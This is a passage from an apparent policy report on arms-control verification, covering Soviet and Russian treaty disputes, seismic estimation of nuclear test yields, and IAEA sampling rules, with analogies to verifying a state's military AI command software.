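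Moscow at first insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It then offered to stop work if the Americans stopped work on their own radars in Greenland and Britain, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it without conditions. American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the dispute continued. Koch and colleagues attribute Gorbachev's decision to American persistence and his desire for better relations with the West.

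American monitoring did reasonably well by Nitze's test of timely detection. It discovered the radar about three years before such a radar would normally be finished, even on the earliest estimate of when construction began. But monitoring did not deter the construction, even though detection was close to certain.

### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

The INF Treaty required each side to destroy all "its" ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, which were at the short end of that range. It did not declare another 72, about 23 percent of the known total, which it had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

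Washington learned of the missiles in early 1990, more than a year and a half after the treaty took effect, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own. Neither inspectors nor satellites had revealed them. American inspectors could have visited every declared Soviet base without seeing one, because the three countries that held them were not parties to the treaty.

The Soviet Union said it had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect, in which case they were arguably no longer "its" missiles. The United States concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably" broken the rules on destroying their re-entry vehicles. But American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements. Hafemeister explains that they did not want to discuss a similar one on their own side, the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with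 the United States.

The US administration pressed the three countries to destroy the missiles, but told the Senate that it would not delay START over them. Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to destroy theirs, while Bulgaria gave conflicting answers. By then the Soviet Union had lost control of its allies, so the missiles presumably had no military value left for Moscow.

If State A promises that "its" command computers run only the published program, State B should note that a close ally of State A could host a different program without breaking the letter of the promise.

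### Russia's 9M729 cruise missile

The second serious INF dispute began long after the treaty's inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last declared missiles were gone. The treaty was permanent, but once inspections ended, each side could monitor compliance only with its own satellites and other intelligence.

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not sea-launched or air-launched ones. A country could test a sea-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, as long as it did not later put the same missile on a mobile launcher. According to the United States, Russia flew a missile to a banned range from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile over shorter distances from a truck. Each test might look legal on its own. Russia apparently replied that the missile in the long-range tests was not the 9M729, the missile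 the United States said violated the treaty.

So the case depended on whether two missiles were the same, and Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing evidence that they were. It showed this evidence to some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. State B could easily end up in the same position. Its spies might learn that the program in State A's bunkers differs from the published one, and State B might be unable to prove this without exposing the spies.

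The Americans also acted slowly. They first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made it public in 2014. At a 2019 hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control*, Paula DeSutter, a former head of verification at the State Department, criticised the Obama administration for failing to raise it between 2010 and 2013. The treaty's commission did not discuss it formally until November 2016, and CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* records that the meeting made no progress. The United States did not name the missile until late 2017 and explained the violation in public a year later. In February 2019 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended that August.

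Russia denied the American accusations and made its own, chiefly that American missile defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles. Evidence from combat since then appears to strengthen the American claim about range. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites Ukrainian officials who said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and that one missile flew 1,200 kilometres, more than twice the distance at which the ban began.

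The missile's effect on the military balance is less clear. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, told the same House hearing that the United States could cancel out Russia's advantage by adapting existing programmes, without building a new missile of the same kind. He thought leaving the treaty was legally justified but politically doubtful, because President Putin had long wanted to escape its limits. Richard Lugar, a former senator who had steered several arms treaties through the Senate, argued that the United States could expose and reverse Russian violations more easily from inside the treaty.

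### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly continued producing anthrax. Ifft notes that this was discovered because of a leak that killed people living nearby. The leak caused the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat until President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

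An accident like this is poor evidence in the short run. The West learned that something had gone wrong in one city, but it could not rule out an innocent explanation and learned little about the size of the programme. The United States had no right to inspect, so it could not settle the question by visiting the site.

The United States also could not easily restore the balance. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little value in them as a deterrent, and Roberts points out that it was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian cheating. Instead, the United States and Britain set up a joint process with Russia to bring it back into compliance. Roberts still listed Russian compliance as doubtful in 2001.

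The military significance of the biological weapons programme is hard to rate. Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but American nuclear forces could still have retaliated. If significance means a change in the nuclear balance, this programme might not count, even though it was the largest deception in the group. This suggests that the definition is too narrow for some weapons.

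### What the Soviet Union destroyed

By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors present to check the work. The missiles could have carried 3,154 warheads.

Hafemeister also lists six smaller problems that the inspectors found. The Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers when it should have moved them separately, made errors in its declared data and failed to give notice when it moved training launchers. Two SS-12 missiles were where they should not have been, and some SS-20s were briefly outside the boundaries of the sites where the Soviet Union was destroying them. In March 1990, Soviet officials refused for ten days to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes these problems mostly to sloppiness and disagreement over procedure. The two sides settled most of them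 by correcting the data, changing the procedure or redrawing a boundary.

These figures cover only declared missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, close to the 650 it had declared, but some American analysts thought it had hundreds more. The destruction count could not by itself prove those analysts wrong, because watching declared missiles being destroyed did not show inspectors whether others were hidden elsewhere.

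### How governments weighed military significance

The President was supposed to compare Soviet violations with Soviet compliance in the March 1993 report, which even dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from its title. Hafemeister also complains that the report mentioned the elimination of the declared INF missiles without giving the number, which the Senate committee had already published.

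Even a crude comparison would have helped give some sense of proportion. The Soviet Union destroyed about 26 missiles for each of the 72 SS-23s it had left undeclared in Eastern Europe. A proper assessment would also need to include where those 72 missiles could have struck.

Despite that one poor report, governments did sometimes consider how significant a violation would be. The Reagan administration, for example, wrote at length about what a nationwide Soviet missile defence could do. But it also wrote in its December 1985 compliance report that "in a fundamental sense, all deliberate Soviet violations are equally important", before conceding that in another sense they were not. A government that believes all deliberate violations are equally important has little reason to compare their significance.

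A case from the 2000s suggests that American responses to possible treaty violations depended only loosely on their military importance. START barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a missile counted as a new type only if it differed substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States chose not to object. The two sides agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two types apart.

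The United States spent six years disputing a radar of doubtful military value and let hundreds of warheads through with a red box. There may have been good reasons for both decisions. The radar dispute came during a campaign to challenge the Soviet record on compliance, while in 2007 both governments wanted to avoid a quarrel. But a state that predicted the American response from the size of the violation would have been wrong both times.

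### Testing Iklé's argument

Krasnoyarsk is the best evidence for Iklé's argument. If the former officials are telling the truth, Soviet leaders expected the radar to be detected and built it anyway because they did not expect a serious response. The biological programme and the SS-23s are weaker tests, since Soviet leaders probably hoped nobody would find out.

The 9M729 case fits his argument about restoring the old balance. The United States responded mainly by ending the treaty, which freed both sides to build the banned missiles. If Vershbow was right that Putin wanted to be rid of the limits, the penalty gave him something he wanted. A threat to withdraw from an agreement deters a state from violating it only if that state wants to keep the agreement.

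This is a serious problem for State B. Its obvious response to a swapped program is to put its missiles back on alert, but that would only return both countries to where they started, and State A might think the swap had been worth trying. State A would lose something only if it had come to value having State B's missiles off alert, perhaps because it too feared a launch caused by a false alarm. And if State A used the swapped program to attack at once, State B might have no missiles left to put back on alert.

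The six minor INF problems fit Iklé's argument less well. The Americans noticed them and complained, and in most cases the Soviet Union changed what it was doing without anyone threatening punishment. DeSutter argues that a country that has made a mistake will correct it, while one that refuses probably meant to cheat. This is a useful but imperfect test of intent, because a deliberate cheater might also back down over something small. Still, detection alone can be enough when both sides want the treaty to work.

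The outcome of the Krasnoyarsk dispute does not fit Iklé's argument neatly either. Iklé put most of his faith in punishment, but Gorbachev gave in without any military penalty aimed at the radar, apparently because he wanted START and better relations. The threat to withhold START could be called a punishment, but it required much less of the United States than the arms build-up Iklé had in mind, and it depended on Gorbachev wanting what the Americans could offer.

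Successes like this are rare. Looking back over forty years, Roberts found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime. Koch and colleagues compared Krasnoyarsk with Germany after the First World War, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. Only Krasnoyarsk ended peacefully with the violator back in compliance, and there too a new leader had taken over first.

### Comparing verification across treaties

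Individual cases leave open whether stronger verification goes with better compliance. A comparison from Uppsala University covers more treaties, though it answers a different question. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has
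- how much access inspectors get
- how automatically inspections begin, or whether the other side can delay or refuse them
- how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- what the agreement says about national technical means

The first two features are weighted 2.0, the next two 1.5, and the last two less. These weights are a judgement, and users can adjust them in an online version of the tool to see how the rankings change.

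START scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than risk does. Washington and Moscow could each demand tough checks from the other, while agreements among many countries tended to have weaker checks. With only 31 agreements and such large exceptions, we can have only modest confidence in the average gap.

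The scores describe what a treaty provides for, not how likely it is to detect a violation. The INF Treaty ranked third but still had two serious disputes, both involving gaps that its score does not show. Its inspections did not cover the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, and they had ended years before the United States raised concerns about the 9M729 missile. The Biological Weapons Convention's low score matches its history, but the Antarctic Treaty scored even lower, at 17.35, and that is not evidence of secret weapons in Antarctica. Countries may have had less reason to put them there.

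### Violations nobody found and violations nobody committed

American intelligence found two of the four main violations described here, the radar and the cruise missile. An East German announcement and a fatal accident exposed the other two. These are famous cases and not a random sample, so two in four is not a reliable estimate of how often monitoring catches cheating. Including the small INF breaches that inspectors noticed would raise the figure, and including violations that nobody has discovered would lower it by an unknown amount. Luck played a part in exposing two of the four, which is at least a reason to suspect that other violations stayed hidden.

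Governments also sometimes suspect violations that have not happened, so a list of accusations is an unreliable list of violations. After 1998 most Western intelligence agencies believed that Iraq still had banned weapons. Investigators learned only after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had probably destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 war. The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. In 1990 the United States also withdrew a charge that Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded an agreed limit.

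The record is also lopsided because much of it comes from American reports about Soviet and Russian behaviour. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint about the American radars in Greenland and Britain had some technical merit, but it never led to a campaign like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Sceptics read this history as proof that arms control fails. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) says that the results over a century have been "predictably disadvantageous for the United States". Koch and colleagues also conclude that deterring a determined violator may be nearly impossible. They studied only cases in which someone had cheated and concede that this might make their sample look skewed, but reply that agreements nobody violated are rare.

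That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a treaty with one violation may also have prevented twenty others, and those leave no trace. Iklé's argument is hard to test for the same reason. If fear of a strong response stopped a Soviet general from proposing a second illegal radar, there may be no record of it.

Compliance is just as hard to interpret. Podvig and Woolf point out that some treaties mostly confirmed what both sides would have done anyway, and no one needs to deter a country from building weapons it does not want. The INF Treaty did force real cuts, so the destruction of 1,846 Soviet missiles is better evidence of deterrence than most. But relations had already improved before the signing, and Gorbachev wanted the agreement. He might have destroyed all the missiles even if he had thought the Americans could not check.

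## How measurement error shaped the nuclear test limits

In most of the disputes over missiles and radars, the hard part was detecting them. American instruments easily detected large underground nuclear tests, but the two sides argued about what the signals meant.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so any monitoring network would record some events that could be either. The Americans wanted to inspect some of these sites each year, but they and the Soviets never agreed on how many.

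Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that in the winter of 1962–63 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and Kennedy asked for eight to ten. In their account, the Soviet Union would accept three automatic seismic stations on its territory, and the United States thought seven might be enough. People often remember those station numbers, three and seven, as the final gap over annual inspections.

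Seismology could provide only part of the answer, and in the late 1950s that part was poor. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958, there had been only one fully contained underground test, of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The experts discussed a global network of about 170 stations. The Soviet side expected it to leave about 20 events a year as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion unidentified, and the American side expected about 100. The next year Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the figure was more like 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists put the figure for those two countries at about zero.

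Several errors had pushed Romney's estimate in the same direction. He thought that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred each year, while later counts gave about 7,500. He also underestimated the network's ability to detect small events. Seismologists had not yet found the best way to tell earthquakes from explosions, which is to compare the waves that travel through the deep Earth with those that travel along its surface. When the deep waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's.

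Measurement error could also hide a nuclear test. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton device about 350 metres under New Mexico, but the depth calculated from seismic data was about 130 kilometres. Under the inspection rules Moscow had proposed, the explosion would have passed as an earthquake.

The American number also rested on a guess that inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified events would deter cheating. Washington proposed that share in 1960, and officials expected it to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By 1962, better earthquake records suggested that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year above the same magnitude would remain unidentified. Thirty percent of that is three to five, which is close to what Khrushchev was offering. The comparison is a little unfair to Kennedy, because by then the Americans also wanted to ban smaller tests, and smaller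 earthquakes are much more common. The same seismology could support many different numbers of inspections, depending on how small a test one worried about.

The Soviet number had even less to do with earthquakes. Moscow proposed three inspections in 1961 and barely adjusted its offer as the estimates changed. Its negotiators said the number was a political matter and that the West could use inspections to spy. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that a complete ban would have passed even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

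In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the end of the 1960s, American monitoring had reached the level Washington wanted in 1963, although nobody built the Geneva network.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two sides arrived at this number. The head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense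 insisted on at least 150, and raised the American offer. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so the final choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.

Designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be, so the negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. It did not cover the other country's errors in measuring the explosion.

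Both countries said they would observe the limit from 1976, although the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

### Estimating a yield from seismic waves

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, explains how American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test. They began with the first waves to arrive at distant stations, which travel through the body of the Earth. At each station they measured the height of the wave, A, in nanometres, and the length of one cycle, T, in seconds:

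magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + a correction for distance

Seismologists averaged the magnitudes from many stations and converted the result into kilotons, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The formula was a problem because nearly all of those explosions were American or French.

The government's own formula was secret, but Richards and Zavales give published ones for the two main test sites, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

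Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, making a legal Soviet test look about three times as large as it was.

The difference comes from the rock beneath the two sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the rock under the Soviet site is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. Analysts therefore had to subtract a "bias" correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The right correction in this example is about 0.4, and the Office reports differences of 0.3 to 0.4 between the sites.

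An American test gave early warning of this problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

The best way to find the right correction was to record a few Soviet explosions of known yield. The treaty required the two sides to exchange such data, but only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify a treaty they did not think they could verify.

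### How far off an estimate could be

The Office of Technology Assessment describes accuracy with an "uncertainty factor". A factor of 2 means that if analysts multiply and divide their estimate by 2, the true yield will lie between the two results 95 percent of the time. The office gives three main figures for large Soviet tests:

| Seismic method | Uncertainty factor | 95 percent range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
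|---|---|---|
| The figure officials usually quoted | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several kinds of wave combined, without calibrating the Soviet site | 1.5 to 1.6 | 100 to 225 (for a factor of 1.5) |
| Several kinds of wave combined, after calibrating the site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

Combining estimates from different waves reduces random error because their errors are largely independent and partly cancel out. Calibrating the site by recording explosions of known yield there removes most of the error in the bias correction.

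Suppose the uncertainty factor is 1.5 and the Soviet Union tests a device of exactly 150 kilotons, which is legal. Errors are as likely to be high as low, so the estimate is above 150 kilotons half the time. It falls between 100 and 225 kilotons about 95 percent of the time. The remaining 5 percent splits evenly between the two ends, so the estimate exceeds 225 kilotons about one time in 40.

Because countries tested often, one that obeyed the treaty but tested right up to the limit would eventually produce a reading that looked like a serious violation. If the Soviet Union carried out 20 tests at the limit, the chance that at least one would read above 225 kilotons is about 40 percent (1 − 0.975²⁰). If the measurement uncertainty is a factor of 2, the Office of Technology Assessment puts that chance at 92 percent.

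These calculations cover only random errors, which vary from one test to the next. An error in the bias correction is systematic, meaning it shifts every estimate in the same direction. More tests would not reveal it, because the estimates for a hundred legal tests would all tend to be too high.

### The "likely violation"

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. In the example above, half the right correction lowers the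 estimate for a legal test from 470 kilotons to about 265, which still looks like a violation.

The government raised the correction several times over the next decade. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, says it was still much too low that year. By his account, six agencies split evenly on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had, while the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA thought it had not. The disagreement was over the size of the bias correction, and President Reagan broke the tie by charging Moscow with a "likely" violation.

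Two main pieces of evidence supported the charge that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit. First, its largest tests had higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but the difference in rock would produce this even if the Soviet tests were within the limit. Second, the largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site had grown about two years after the signing, which might mean that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then stopped. But the site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and some seismologists suggested that the Soviet Union had moved its bigger tests there from its Arctic site.

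The wider record was more consistent with compliance. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, and so did about the same number of American tests when analysts treated them the same way. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues studied the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986, also using surface waves where they could. Their estimates averaged 149.7 kilotons, though this figure depends on the bias correction of 0.35 that they chose. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory also concluded from statistical studies that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

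Some officials treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked William Burns, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to explain the charge of Soviet violations. He said that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". But an inability to confirm compliance is not evidence of cheating. By Burns's reasoning, a Soviet violation could seem more likely simply because American instruments were less accurate.

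Hafemeister believes the 1987 decision was politically driven, because the charge reduced the pressure on Washington to join Gorbachev in a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine make a similar argument. Hafemeister took part in the dispute and Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, so their account of the other side's motives deserves some caution. Their technical complaint is stronger because it rests on geology that several government panels had accepted.

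### The case for measuring on site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure test yields with a method called CORRTEX. Before a test, a team drills a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the nuclear device and lowers an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. A bigger explosion sends out a faster shock wave, so the recording gives an estimate of the yield. Officials said the method had an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in the kinds of rock Americans had experience with.

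Robert Barker, who led the test-limit negotiations, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test the Americans estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have been as large as 300. He said violations of this size now mattered because most Soviet long-range missile warheads had yields of around 500 kilotons, and a test at 300 to 450 would help in developing them.

Barker's first statement was misleading because the 95 percent refers to the whole range from 75 to 300 kilotons, and most of the probability lies near the middle. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. The chance of two such tests both measuring that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000.

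But this multiplication has the same weakness as Milburn and Watman's calculation about hidden missiles, because it assumes that the errors are independent. If the Americans had subtracted too large a bias correction, they would have underestimated the yield of every Soviet test, and if the Soviet Union had known this, it could have exploited the error repeatedly. The administration was right that seismologists had too little data from inside the Soviet Union to rule this out. The original treaty also gave the Americans no way to check the yields that Moscow would report for its calibration tests.

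The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) gives another argument for going to the site. A cheater can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Inspectors at the site could see the cavity, and the cheater would have to distort the cable measurement as well as the seismic one.

Seismologists replied that CORRTEX was less direct than it sounded, because it also infers the yield from moving rock. A one-metre error in the surveyed distance between the cable and the device changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the interval over which analysts average the cable readings. For an American test of 62 kilotons, a fairly long interval gave 110 kilotons and a shorter one gave 60, but the analysts knew which to choose only from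 earlier tests in similar rock.

Seismologists also pointed out that their own methods could estimate yields to within a factor of 1.3 once the Soviet test site had been calibrated. Calibration would take only a few on-site measurements, after which the foreign teams could leave. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons. Both the seismologists and the administration therefore had good reason to send Americans to the site, and their technical disagreement was mainly about how often the Americans needed to return.

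The bigger disagreement was about a complete test ban. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because work on CORRTEX took time away from preparing to verify a ban.

The official standard for "adequate" accuracy also changed. In 1974 the government accepted a factor of 2 at a 90 percent confidence level, which is a factor of about 2.3 at the 95 percent level it used later (the Office of Technology Assessment says about 2.5). By the late 1980s the acceptable factor was 1.3, the same accuracy that officials claimed for CORRTEX. The office noted that many people thought this match was the only reason for the new standard. A better reason would have been that a violation of a given size had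 become more dangerous. Barker argued that it had, but his argument doesn't explain why the factor should be 1.3.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. According to press reports, CORRTEX readings of the Nevada test were about 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department said the test conformed to the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'" and added that Soviet seismic instruments, the kind that American officials considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons.

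The State Department's explanation was reasonable, because a measurement uncertain by a factor of 1.3 could easily give a reading of 163 kilotons for a legal test. The same reasoning had always applied to readings of Soviet tests.

The Soviet half of the experiment helped settle the bias question because it gave the Americans their own on-site measurement of an explosion in Kazakhstan. Hafemeister thinks the earlier seismic evidence should have been enough, but that it took CORRTEX to change the politics. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the words "likely violation" from its annual compliance report, but still said that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

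That September, the Senate intelligence committee ruled out any major Soviet violation. It said the record was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, for which it could see no clear military reason. Later that month the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with a new protocol that allowed on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons and CORRTEX measurements of those above 50 kilotons.

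The committee thought that even under the new rules, the Soviet Union could test slightly above 150 kilotons without the Americans being certain. Much larger tests would be much harder to hide. To hide a 300-kiloton test, for example, the Soviet Union might need to spend several years and hundreds of millions of dollars digging a huge cavity, and might still get caught.

### Missed violations and false accusations

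A government with an imperfect measurement has to decide how high a reading must be before it accuses anyone. If it sets the line low, it will accuse countries that obeyed the treaty, and if it sets the line high, it will miss some that did not. For a single test and an uncertainty factor of 1.5, assuming that the errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances are:

| Accuse if the estimate is above | Legal 150-kiloton test wrongly accused | 200-kiloton test missed | 300-kiloton test missed |
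|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 190 kilotons | 13% | 40% | 1% |
| 225 kilotons | 2.5% | 72% | 8% |
| 300 kilotons | under 0.1% | 97.5% | 50% |

The Office of Technology Assessment compared judging compliance with the test limit to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police do not stop a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, because neither the radar nor the speedometer is that accurate, but they do stop one whose reading is over 65. Similarly, it suggested that an estimated yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. That threshold would catch nearly every 300-kiloton test, but it would also wrongly flag about one in eight legal tests at the limit. This error rate seems too high for a public charge of cheating, though it might be acceptable for a private question.

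Setting the bias correction too low in 1977 had much the same effect as lowering the line. In the earlier example, half the right correction made a legal test read about 265 kilotons on average. Even a cautious line of 225 kilotons would then lead to a false accusation for almost four in five such tests, but the chance of missing a 200-kiloton test would fall from 72 percent to about 2 percent. The panel called its choice "conservative", which was true only if missing a violation was the only mistake that mattered.

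The Office of Technology Assessment argued that random error gives a cheater no opportunity, because nobody can predict its direction. This argument works better for repeated cheating than for a single test. If only estimates above 225 kilotons are treated as violations, a country that tests once at 200 kilotons will probably go undetected, and the office conceded that a country could explain away a rare, slight excess as an accident. If the country carries out five such tests, the chance that all of them go undetected falls to about 19 percent.

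Only better measurement can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 190-kiloton threshold would lead to false accusations in about 4 percent of legal tests at the limit, instead of 13 percent, and a 300-kiloton test would almost never be missed.

State B would face a similar choice if its deployment proof relied on a physical measurement. A computer's power use varies from one run to the next, whereas a cryptographic hash either matches the published program or does not. If State B also judged State A's computers by what is normal on its own, differences in hardware could make the published program look like a swapped one. It would do better to calibrate the measuring device on State A's machines while they run a known program. The two countries should also agree on which readings count as a violation before anyone takes a measurement. In 1987 the American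 agencies were still arguing about the bias correction after they knew which verdict each value would support.

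## How likely detection must be to deter cheating

Better instruments reduce measurement error, but inspectors still cannot check everything. If State A has hundreds of launch computers, State B has to decide how many to check and how often. The right number and frequency depend on how likely detection must be to deter State A from cheating.

### The IAEA's numbers

The IAEA's significant quantity is roughly how much nuclear material a state would need to make one bomb, including what it would lose in manufacturing. How quickly inspectors must notice a theft depends on how long the state would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The current figures from the IAEA glossary, last revised in 2022, include:

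| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times are for a state that has already built every facility it needs, practised on substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. Most states would probably take longer.

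When inspectors check a sample of items, the agency commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of picking at least one that the state has tampered with. It calls these levels low, medium and high. It generally sets the false alarm probability at about 1 percent.

Copying these figures directly into an agreement on military AI would be a mistake. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is civilian. In arms control, two rivals check whether each is keeping to limits on its weapons, and no general formula exists. The IAEA's sampling method is still useful, because the arithmetic is the same for any set of objects.

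### How many units to check

Suppose a site holds N items and the state has altered d of them. Inspectors pick n items at random. Any particular altered item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d escape is roughly:

(1 − n/N)^d

If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

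The IAEA uses this rule and rounds the result up. With 200 items, 10 of them altered, and a 90 percent detection target (β = 0.1), the rule gives 41.1 checks, which rounds up to 42, though an exact calculation shows that 41 are enough. If the state has altered only one item, inspectors must check 180.

| Altered items out of 200 | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
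| 10 | 5 | 14 | 42 |
| 5 | 9 | 26 | 74 |
| 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |

The IAEA calculates d, the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, by dividing that quantity by the amount in each container. The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so d is ten if each container holds 0.8 kilograms and one if each holds 8 kilograms.

A state could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. The inspectors would then be almost certain to pick an altered container, but they might not notice the missing material. If ten items have been altered and the inspectors' instrument detects an alteration only half the time, 42 checks give about a 67 percent chance of detection instead of 90 percent. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods, some quick and some precise.

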